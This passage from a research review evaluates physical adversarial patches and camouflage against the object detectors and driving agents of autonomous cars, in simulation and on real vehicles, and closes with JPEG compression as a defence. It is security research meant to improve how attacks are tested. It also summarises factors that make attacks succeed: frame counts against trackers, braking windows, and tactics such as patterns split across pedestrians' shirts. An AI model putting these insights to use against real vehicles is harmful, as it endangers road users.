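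Effects that were not significant here may still be real, because the model has 26 coefficients and only 40 successes to estimate them from. Each of the nine kinds of weather has about ten configurations, so a real difference of 30 percentage points in success rate between two of them could easily go unnoticed. Success rates were 56% for Faster R-CNN, 48% for DETR and 38% for YOLOv11, but with about 29 configurations per detector, gaps of this size can arise by chance. The attack on Faster R-CNN also used a different kind of loss from the other two, so any difference in success rate may not be due to the detector alone.

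Oddly, all four optimisation methods succeeded in between 41% and 57% of cases, although the simplest calculates the gradient four times per attack and the most elaborate does so 80 times. Perhaps the extra refinement adds little once an object is covered in strong, noisy colours. The sample of 100 includes no random texture to test this idea, but a second experiment does.

### What a random texture does at night

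In the sample of 100, the optimiser made each texture for the weather in which it was scored. The lack of a weather effect suggests that an attacker who knows the forecast can often find a texture that works, whatever the weather. These results don't show whether a texture made for a sunny day still works in the rain.

In the second experiment, Phute and colleagues optimised one texture for one car against DETR, with no limit on colour changes. They optimised it from a single view, taken by the raised fixed camera at noon under a clear sky, and did not change it afterwards. They compared it with the car's original paint, a random texture and three published camouflages. The table gives mAP50 for most of these, including RAUCA, the strongest of the published camouflages. The weather rows all use the raised fixed camera, and the last four rows are at noon under a clear sky.

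| Condition | Original paint | Random texture | ALLUDE texture | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
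| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed camera in front | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Phute and colleagues' optimised texture reduced mAP50 to zero in all nine kinds of weather, which is consistent with their claim that it suppresses detection whatever the weather. But in five of the nine (dusk, night, medium rain, heavy rain and heavy fog), a random texture also brought mAP50 to 0.10 or below, so the zeros there are no evidence that the optimisation worked. At night, for example, DETR could find the car in its normal paint but not in noisy paint of any kind. The good evidence comes from clear noon and from light and medium fog, where the random texture had no effect, with weaker support from light rain.

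Two of the published camouflages, CAMOU and FCA, sometimes hid the car less effectively than a random texture. In heavy fog, DETR detected the car under CAMOU with an mAP50 of 1.00 but never detected it under the random texture. In light rain, its mAP50 was 0.98 under FCA and 0.53 under the random texture.

Many scores are exactly 0 or 1, probably because the camera is fixed. It films a parked car for 48 nearly identical frames, so DETR tends to find the car in all of them or in none. Each weather result therefore provides little more evidence than a single image.

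When the camera moved, the optimised texture did less damage than the random one on the flyover and the tight orbit, and equal damage on the wide orbit. In the sample of 100, however, attacks succeeded in 65% of the tight orbits. Those textures were optimised over the whole orbit, whereas this one was optimised from a single view, and the sample also covered other objects and detectors. RAUCA clearly beat random noise on only one moving path, the wide orbit.

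### Fixed patterns against many detectors

Two other groups used the second approach on a larger scale in CARLA. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) loaded published patterns from 23 attacks into the simulator and tested them on 48 detectors. For each attack they rendered 7,200 images, covering ten kinds of weather, eight directions, two camera heights, five distances and three locations. Every attack had the same camera positions and light, which is hard to arrange outdoors. In total they ran more than 8,000 evaluations.

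Their main measure is recall, because they regard missed objects as the purpose of these attacks. The success rate is the relative fall in recall:

ASR = 1 − recall with the attack / recall without it

The detectors' average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for pedestrians. Some patterns had a negative success rate on pedestrians, meaning the detector found the pedestrian more often with the pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues point out that a conspicuous pattern may draw attention to the person wearing it.

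The gap between vehicles and pedestrians agrees with the ALLUDE sample, but the comparison is uneven because many vehicle attacks cover the whole car body and use a 3D model in the optimisation, while most pedestrian attacks are flat patches. ALLUDE used the same method for both and still found a gap, so the type of pattern probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Lian and colleagues also report mAP50 for each detector, with a random pattern as a control. The table gives results for five detectors and ACTIVE, one of the strongest vehicle camouflages.

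| Detector | No pattern | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 92.9% | 79.1% | 76.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 88.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| DINO | 78.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2% | 37.5% | 14.1% |
| DETR | 63.6% | 11.4% | 4.8% |

ACTIVE lowers YOLOv5's mAP50 by 14.2 percentage points, while a random pattern alone lowers it by 12.6. Optimising the pattern adds most with Faster R-CNN, but even there a random pattern accounts for well over half of the drop.

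The choice of detector makes a very large difference in this table, although it made no significant difference in the ALLUDE sample. What the attacker knew about the detector can explain both results. Phute and colleagues optimised each texture against the detector they then scored, and the attacks had some success against all three. Lian and colleagues tested patterns that other people had made for other, mostly older detectors. Some recent detectors, including the YOLO series, resisted these patterns well, although a high score on ordinary images did not guarantee resistance.

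Lian and colleagues tested attacks with fixed patterns and found them weaker than the original papers had reported. When the team removed rain, snow, fog, night and distant positions from the tests on YOLOv7, the attacks became notably stronger. Because these conditions were all removed together, we can't tell which of them had protected the detector.

### A patch on a moving car

The 2025 benchmark *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, whose success rates appear in an earlier section, scores detectors while the target car is driving. Its AP figures vary with the location.

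The researchers optimised a patch on images taken from 20 metres behind a car as it drove through one CARLA map. They then put the patch on a car driving through a different map and tested YOLOv5, which they had retrained on CARLA images, on 400 frames. They did this with two pairs of maps. The table gives the detector's AP. DAS and TPA are camouflages that cover the car's surface.

| What is on the car | Tested in Town04 | Tested in Town03 |
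|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Random patch | 24.3% | 58.2% |
| Optimised patch | 16.5% | 37.2% |
| Random texture | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| DAS | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| TPA | 62.5% | 50.6% |

A random patch needs no training images, so the rise in AP from 24.3% in Town04 to 58.2% in Town03 must come from the test map, the route or the particular random pattern. This 34-point difference is larger than the effect of optimising the patch, which was 8 points in Town04 and 21 in Town03. A study that used only Town03 would have reported an AP of 37.2% under the optimised patch, more than twice the 16.5% in Town04.

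The optimised patch gives the lowest scores, but the camouflages are better evidence of an adversarial effect. In Town04, DAS lowers AP by 42 points more than a random texture does.

Retraining may explain why a random patch lowered AP by a surprising 75 points. The detectors had learned to detect CARLA's clean cars almost perfectly, but may have failed on cars with a coloured panel because they had not been trained on any. If so, detectors trained on more varied vehicles should lose less AP, but the benchmark did not test this.

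### Real places rebuilt from photographs

CARLA's towns are fictional, so nobody can check a result by testing a printed patch at the same location. In *AdvScene* (May 2026), Yuan and Zhang photograph a real place from many sides and reconstruct it by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until the rendered cloud matches the photographs, and can then render the scene from new viewpoints. Yuan and Zhang add the patch as more blobs, held close to the surface of the target object.

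They don't summarise an attack in one success rate. They look for its "operational envelope", the set of conditions in which one fixed patch works:

E = { θ : S(θ) = 1 }

Here θ stands for the camera's position, direction and zoom, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose a patch on a stop sign works only at distances of 5 to 12 metres. A car approaching at 50 km/h crosses those 7 metres in about half a second, or 15 frames of video at 30 frames per second. We can use the envelope, the set of conditions where S(θ) is 1, to find which half second to examine. Whether such a short attack matters depends on what the car had already detected.

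To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven real objects: three traffic signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took an average of about 305 photographs per scene, from many positions, and rendered the reconstructed scene from matching positions. For comparison, they also warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto the image, much as a compositing test does. The attack targeted an image classifier and succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

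The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs, the reconstructed ones in 45.96% of the renderings and the warped ones in 51.72%. Yuan and Zhang define consistency as 100% minus the difference from the printed patches' success rate, which gives 99.30% for the reconstructed patches and 93.54% for the warped ones. Their breakdown by distance and viewing angle (0° is straight on) is more informative.

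| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Reconstruction | Warped patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
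| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

The third row shows why close, oblique views mislead. A flat print looks narrower as the camera moves to the side. At 75° it appears about a quarter as wide as from the front, and fine details of the pattern run together. According to Yuan and Zhang, the warped version keeps too much of its frontal appearance. A tester relying on it would have predicted success in six in ten views, but the real patch succeeded in about one in 500.

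But a steep angle doesn't always stop a patch from working. At 1 to 3 metres, the printed patches worked best at angles above 45°. The groups may contain different mixtures of objects, so angle may not be the only difference between them.

The figure of 99.30% also makes the reconstruction look more accurate than it is. The measure compares overall rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel out, and it could be 100% even if the printed and rendered attacks succeeded in entirely different views. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimates success by about 15 to 17 percentage points. The warped patch is closer, underestimating it by 11 or 12 points. Cars mostly have to recognise signs from more than 3 metres away. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge the problem and concentrate their further tests on near and medium distances.

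Those tests run YOLOv8 and RT-DETR on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, recorded by Waymo's cars. Each scene has 2,457 rendered views. A patch usually works best near the view for which the attacker made it, and weakens as the camera turns, moves away or zooms out. Tilting the camera sideways matters much less, because the patch keeps its size and shape in the image. In the driving scenes, the range of views in which a patch works is lopsided, since a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. This range also differs between the two detectors for the same patch, so a tester can't infer one detector's range from the other's.

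Larger patches were stronger, but they failed in the same kinds of view. The geometric part of expectation over transformation (EOT), the random variation described earlier, made patches work across a wider range of views. In tests on classifiers, patches optimised without EOT had almost no success away from their original view. Adding random changes of perspective, size and angle restored most of that success, while blur and camera noise alone achieved almost nothing. Penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns made little difference to where a patch worked.

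All of these larger tests use rendered images. The physical check involved no detector, and the scenes do not vary in weather or lighting.

### Stickers on 14,651 photographed signs

Hingun's REAP benchmark adds simulated patches to real photographs, adjusting perspective and lighting for each sign. The attacker knows the detector fully but must optimise a single pattern for all signs of a given kind, using just five photographs. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong label. The table shows how often three detectors failed in this way.

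| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| One, 10 by 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| One, 10 by 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two, 10 by 20 inches each | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

Hingun's main finding in 2023, that existing patches fail on most realistic images, holds for the two smaller patch sizes. With two large patches, the detectors failed on at least half of the signs, and Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 72.9% to 18.2%. Hingun argues that patches this large may be less of a threat because people can easily notice them, but that would help only if somebody noticed and removed them before a car drove past.

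The result also depends on how many classes the signs are divided into. In a simpler version of the benchmark, with 11 classes based on shape and size, an attacker with 50 photographs succeeded with the middle-sized patch on 56% of the signs for Faster R-CNN and 53% for YOLOF.

Hingun used this simpler version to test a common shortcut, in which researchers paste a drawing of a clean sign onto a street photograph and attack that. The success rates in this test exclude signs that the detector missed without a patch.

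| Patch and sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 inches, drawn sign | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| 10 by 10 inches, photographed sign | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches, drawn sign | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches, photographed sign | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

Tests on drawn signs overstated the success of every attack compared with tests on photographs, and the smaller patch lost the most effectiveness on photographs. The amount of overstatement also varied by type of sign, so there is no simple correction.

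Lighting explains much of the difference. When Hingun left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Without the adjustment, a patch pasted onto a shaded sign keeps its full brightness and stands out more than a printed patch could. Leaving out the correct perspective had a smaller effect.

Poor light can help or hinder an attacker, depending on how much of the object the pattern covers. In the ALLUDE experiment, a noisy texture covering the whole car was more damaging at dusk and night, when the car itself was harder to recognise. On a traffic sign, shade dulls a small sticker but leaves the rest of the sign legible.

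REAP's patches are still digital. To check their realism, Hingun photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch and measured how closely the simulated patch matched the real one in position and colour. The match was good, but the test did not compare the detectors' errors on simulated and real patches.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

A manufacturer's own software may behave differently from any of these public detectors. In 2025, researchers reported the first large-scale test of physical attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks from academic papers worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most of this success did not carry over to other systems. Overall success rates were much lower than the academic results suggested. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had reported success against a commercial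 system, but its attack was among those that did not generalise.

The researchers traced part of the difference to what they call spatial memorisation. Once such a system has detected a sign, it remembers the sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to succeed in every frame, because one clear view is enough for the car to remember it. If a patch hides the sign in 90% of frames, and the car has 20 independent chances to see it, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of only

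0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Memory of earlier frames helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign. If frames were independent, a patch that works in only 10% of them would be detected at least once in 20 frames with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The true probability would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. Memory would still favour creating a false sign over hiding a real one, and neither a frame-by-frame success rate nor an mAP score measures that difference.

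### Which simulated findings have a physical counterpart?

Few of the factors that matter in simulation have had a matching test with a printed pattern and a real camera.

| Finding in simulation | Closest physical evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed pattern weakens when the viewpoint changes | Within 1 metre, the printed patches of Yuan and Zhang fell from 62.6% success to 0.2% as the angle grew | A detector as the target, and an explanation of the opposite result at 1–3 metres |
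| A fixed pattern weakens with distance | The same patches succeeded in 49–67% of views at 1–3 metres and 20–25% beyond 3 metres | Distances typical of driving |
| Lighting changes the success rate | Hingun checked the simulated colours against photographs | The detectors' errors on the printed patches |
| A pattern made for one detector can fail on another | Most academic attacks did not carry over between commercial cars | A way to separate the detector's effect from the effect of memory |
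| Pedestrians are harder to hide than vehicles | No matched test | The same attack method on both, in the same street |
| Rain and fog change the success rate | No matched test | Printed patterns filmed in bad weather |

The large effect of random patterns in CARLA has not been tested physically either, and an earlier road test by Cao and colleagues points the other way. In that test, a blank sheet of paper did not stop the detector from finding the pedestrian. Both results could be right, since a plain white sheet is a milder control than a random pattern and a pedestrian is not a car. Driving a car with a panel of printed random noise past a camera would be an inexpensive way to test whether the simulator exaggerates the effect.

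## Does fooling the detector make the simulated car drive wrongly?

Fooling the detector sometimes makes the simulated car drive wrongly, but less often than the detector's errors suggest. One patch had a 71% success rate against a detector but never made the car run a stop sign. Another had a 62% success rate against a different detector and made the car run the stop sign in every run at 35 mph, because the detector missed the sign at the distance that mattered for stopping.

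Most of the tests described so far are model-level tests, in which the researcher scores the detector's output on a set of images. Zhu and colleagues tested their patched trucks in CARLA this way. In a system-level test, software that relies on the camera drives the simulated car, and the researcher scores what the car does. The test is closed-loop if each driving command affects the images the camera records next. For example, a car that slows down for a false stop sign keeps the patch in view for longer.

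### From a wrong box to a wrong manoeuvre

In conventional driving software, a detection passes through several stages before it affects the brakes. A tracker first links the boxes from successive frames, starting a track only after several detections in a row and deleting it only after several misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list the settings of three trackers. The one in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, needs four detections to start a track and six misses to delete it. The one in Autoware, an open-source system, needs three and five, and one from a research paper needs four and 40. A false box or a miss in a single frame therefore has no effect.

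The software may then combine the camera's results with those of other sensors. Lidar can detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses, but it is much less useful for reading a sign. An extra sensor also helps less if its reading depends on the detector. On the small test car in *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026), the software measures the distance to a stop sign from the depth pixels inside the detector's outline of the sign, so when the detector misses the sign, the software also loses the depth camera's distance reading.

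A planner then decides what to do, using rules about routes, obstacles and right of way. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still brake for a badly fitting box, but scoring boxes can't show whether they're right, because braking depends on the planner.

### How many frames must the detector miss?

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. Its camera records 20 frames per second, and its detector normally finds the sign from 40 metres away. The car can brake at up to 6.0 m/s², the harder of two rates that Wang and colleagues tested. Its braking distance is

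v² / 2a = 13.4² / (2 × 6.0) ≈ 15 metres

The car covers the 25 metres between first detection and the last possible braking point in 1.9 seconds, which is about 37 frames. If the detector misses the sign in all 37, the car can't stop in time, even if the detector works perfectly from then on. In general, for a detection range D and a frame rate f, the number of frames is

N = f × (D − v² / 2a) / v

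The table gives N for three speeds and for both braking rates.

| Speed | Braking at 6.0 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 53 frames | 39 frames |
| 30 mph | 37 frames | 20 frames |
| 35 mph | 25 frames | 5 frames |

A car that is moving faster or brakes more gently has to start braking earlier, so the attacker has fewer frames in which to fool the detector. Every tenth of a second that the software takes to react removes two more frames.

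If the car at 30 mph has tracked the sign from 40 metres away, a tracker with Apollo's settings deletes the track after six misses in a row. The attack works if those misses come just before the braking point and the planner hasn't already slowed the car. The tracker that needs 40 misses to delete a track keeps it, because only 37 frames are available.

A patch's effect on driving also depends on the tracker's rule for starting a track, which here requires four detections in a row. If a patch hides the sign in a random half of the 37 frames, the chance of four detections in a row is about 72%, so the tracker will probably pick up the sign. If the patch hides the sign in 90% of frames, that chance is only about 0.3%. The commercial cars in the previous section need only one detection, so they are harder to fool.

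Tsai and colleagues measured the effect of duration on their physical test car. They started the attack once the car had a stable detection of the stop sign, and counted late braking as a failure to stop.

| Duration of the attack | Frames without a detection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 second | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 seconds | 48–58 | 100% |

These figures apply to one slow indoor car, but they show the same dependence on unbroken misses.

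### Hidden stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang and colleagues were the first to measure this gap for published stop-sign attacks. They used patches from three attacks, those of Eykholt and colleagues, *Seeing isn't Believing* and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, and reproduced two of the attacks because no source code was available. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from a driver's position at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

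They then drove a car in SVL, another driving simulator, and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. The car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. It made ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

| Attack | Detector | Success against the detector | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
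| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The 71.2% success rate overstates the patch's effect because it is an unweighted average over nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 never detected even a clean sign in the five bands beyond 20 metres. By the same calculation, a clean sign has a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the patch added only 4.8 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

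The other attacks also tended to fail at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the line. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* in 90.4% of frames, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. Earlier attackers optimised patches on all sign sizes equally often, but an approaching sign looks small for most of the drive and grows quickly at the end. At a steady speed, the number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so a width of 30 pixels occurs four times as often as 60. Wang and colleagues sampled sizes in that proportion. They also limited the optimisation to distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where braking must begin.

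The table shows how often the car ran the sign before and after the redesign. It leaves out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 | 0% to 100% | – | – |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLOv3 | 0% to 40% | 0% to 100% | – |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLOv5 | 0% to 10% | 0% to 80% | 0% to 100% |

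The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had an overall success rate of only 62.3% against the detector. The 10% result at 25 mph required an additional smoothness penalty. Success rose with speed, as expected from the timing example.

The result also depended on the car's tracker settings and braking. At 35 mph with gentle braking, the original YOLOv5 patch made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, the rate was zero for both. The redesigned patch succeeded in about 98% of runs across all the settings.

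Older patches may sometimes affect driving. When Wang and colleagues tested a published adversarial T-shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs, and in 82% after the redesign. They list no collision rate for ordinary clothing, so a weak detector may have caused some of these collisions.

Their method may also underestimate the effect of attacks, because it deletes each detection independently. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, and long runs of them make a tracker lose the object.

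### Stop signs on pedestrians' shirts

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested the opposite error, a false stop sign, with their patterned T-shirts in CARLA in February 2026. They needed a driving agent, a complete program that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. It had to obey real stop signs, because an agent that ignores those wouldn't stop for a false one either. Of the 27 agents they tried, only SimLingo, which interprets camera images with a language model, stopped at stop signs and drove on where there were none.

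The researchers removed the stop sign from a junction and placed pedestrians on the pavement. The pedestrians' shirts showed a red camellia with the adversarial pattern hidden in it. For comparison, the researchers also tested the ordinary flower and plain clothes. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the car stopped fully because it detected a stop sign that wasn't there.

| Clothing | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
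|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary camellia | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Camellia with the patch | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A single standing pedestrian wearing the patch biased SimLingo's perception, but the car never stopped. SimLingo reported stop signs an average of 18.2 times per run with the patch, compared with 10.1 when the pedestrian wore plain clothes and 6.0 with no pedestrian.

One reason was the print's small size. The car stopped when the researchers put the same patch on the signpost in place of the real sign, and when they enlarged a pedestrian until the print was as big as a stop sign. For a more realistic attack, they printed half of the pattern on each of two shirts and placed one pedestrian slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up in the camera's view.

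The larger pattern still failed when the pedestrians stood still, but it worked when they walked at about the car's speed, which kept the pattern in view for longer. The researchers suggest that repeated reports of a stop sign slowed the car before it reached the junction, which made a full stop more likely. The timing of the reports probably mattered more than their number, because SimLingo reported more stop signs per run with the standing pair (25.8) than with the walking pair (22.3). It also reported pedestrians far less often when the pair walked.

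The evidence that movement mattered is reasonably good, even with ten runs. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a difference as large as five stops against none would occur about 3% of the time if movement had no effect. The evidence that the adversarial pattern mattered is much weaker, because a difference between five stops and three could easily be chance. On YOLOv5, the detector used to make the patch, the pattern had succeeded in 32.6% of cases and the plain flower in 0.7%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the test was whether the image stopped a car driven by a different model.

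### Agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three open-source entries in the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents, without changing their code. The three agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails) drive from camera images without lidar. The patches targeted the agents' predicted path or braking instead of a detector's boxes, so the study tests the later stages of driving more directly than it tests detection errors.

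| Agent | Patch meant to stop the car | Patch meant to steer the car |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | The car stopped and failed to complete its route | The car stayed in its lane |
| NEAT | The car stopped and failed to complete its route | The car kept following its route |
| Rails | The car stopped and failed to complete its route | No result reported |

Without a patch, all three agents completed both test routes with no infractions. On TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor a patch optimised without allowing for CARLA's lighting stopped the car. Wong and colleagues repeated the test three times with the same result.

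The steering patches fooled the neural networks. On a straight road, for example, TCP's network predicted a path to the left, into the opposing lane, but the car did not follow it. Both TCP and NEAT have a rule that replaces the predicted direction with the direction of the next GPS point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patch made the car leave its lane. The attack on NEAT failed even with its rule switched off, probably because of the controller that converts the predicted path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town.

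No comparable rule prevented the cars from stopping, perhaps because braking is normally the safe response. But the stopping results come from one stretch of road, and the patch was unusually easy to see. CARLA's daylight had bleached its colours, so the researchers turned off the lighting on the patch and made it glow at a fixed brightness, which a printed patch could not do.

TCP's resistance to steering also has limits. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a screen on a car ahead that changed its pattern in response to the victim's movements. In CARLA, they diverted the victim to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 route pairs, and they report high success against both SimLingo and TCP. This attacker is much stronger than one with a fixed poster, but the result shows that small errors can accumulate if the attacker keeps adjusting the pattern.

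### What the driving scores measure

The main scores in these tests come from the Leaderboard. Route completion is the percentage of the route's distance that the car covers. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the version that Wong and colleagues used, multiplies this by an infraction penalty to give the driving score:

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

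The penalty starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle, 0.70 for each red light run and 0.80 for each stop sign run. If a car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, it counts as blocked and its route ends.

The driving score can rank a more dangerous failure above a less dangerous one. If a patch makes a car stop for good 40% of the way along its route, with no infractions, the car scores 40, while a car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route scores 50.

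A patch can even raise the score. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6² = 36. If a patch stops the same car halfway, before either collision, it scores 50. The CARLA Leaderboard changed its penalty formula because competitors could gain by stopping early. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients), with a coefficient of 0.70 for hitting a vehicle. The car with two collisions then scores about 42, which is still below the 50 for stopping halfway.

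A study should report each kind of failure separately. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for non-patch attacks, to distinguish a car that freezes from one that leaves the road. Even collision and infraction counts would not reveal a successful diversion by Sun and colleagues' screen, because the attacked car is meant to keep driving normally. The diversion would show up only as a departure from the planned route.

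### Traces of the detector's confidence

*AVATAR* (Sharma, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) falls between the two kinds of test. Its tool runs a detector live in CARLA while the camera car drives, and records a trace of the detector's confidence in a patched vehicle over time. A classifier then uses the trace to judge whether a patch was present.

*AVATAR* collected 100 traces, 40 without a patch and 60 with one. According to its project page, YOLO's confidence stayed above 85% in varied weather and light when there was no patch. With the patch, confidence fell and fluctuated, most of all at noon under a clear sky.

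*Experimental Workflow for AVATAR* explains that CARLA's autopilot drives the car and doesn't depend on the detector being tested, so a patch that hid every vehicle from the detector would not change how the car drives. The traces therefore don't record driving errors, although the paper's abstract describes them as the vehicle's behaviour. They are still more useful than an average over separate images because they show how long each run of low confidence lasts.

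### Choosing between the two kinds of test

Model-level tests take little effort to run and repeat. A researcher can run the same images through dozens of detectors, and a large drop in detection accuracy shows a weakness that any car using that detector would have to compensate for. Even if the car's current planner does this well, the next version of its software may have a planner that does it less well.

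System-level tests come closer to measuring danger, but each result applies only to one car in one scenario. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on driving planners using recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. On one drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners. Across the full set of drives, the collision rate of one planner, GTRS-Dense, never exceeded 3.7%.

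System-level tests are also slow, so samples are small. In the clothing study, a single pedestrian caused no stops in ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. This result does not show that a single pedestrian can never stop the car.

Nor does a detector that still works guarantee safe driving. The vision-language models in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* describe the scene and recommend an action. With a patch on a bus shelter, one of them, LeapVAD, mentioned the pedestrian on the crossing in 48.2% of frames but gave the unsafe recommendation in 68.4%. If both rates cover the same frames, the model mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended driving on in at least a sixth of them. (The study counted recommendations, not collisions.)

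Researchers who can't run a full driving system can make their detector results more useful by publishing the detections frame by frame, with the distance to the target and the results for a clean target. Others could then apply their own tracker and braking distance to the data, much as Wang and colleagues did with their filmed signs.

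## How is the benefit of a defence measured?

A defence is any change to a detector, its training or its input images that is meant to limit the damage from an attack. Measuring its benefit requires at least benign mAP and adversarial mAP, each with and without the defence. If a study reports only a higher adversarial mAP, readers cannot tell whether the defence makes the detector less accurate on streets without adversarial patches, where cars do nearly all of their driving.

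### The four scores

Armory publishes all four scores for its baseline defence, JPEG compression. Saving an image as a JPEG discards fine detail, and HEART's *DoD Tutorial* explains that this can remove pixel changes too small for people to see. A patch is visible, so compression seems less likely to stop it, although it may blur its finest details.

The table gives the results for a Faster R-CNN detector that receives colour and depth, on 20 street-level CARLA images.

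| Scene | mAP without the defence | mAP with JPEG compression | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 89% | −1 point |
| Robust DPatch | 81% | 89% | +8 points |
| Adversarial Patch | 50% | 57% | +7 points |

Compression lowers mAP by one point when there is no attack and raises it by seven or eight points under attack. It recovered almost all of the nine points lost to Robust DPatch, but less than a fifth of the 40 lost to Adversarial Patch. On a separate set of 31 images, compression again lowered mAP by one point without an attack, and raised it by seven and ten points under the two attacks, so the benefit is probably not due to the choice of the 20 images.

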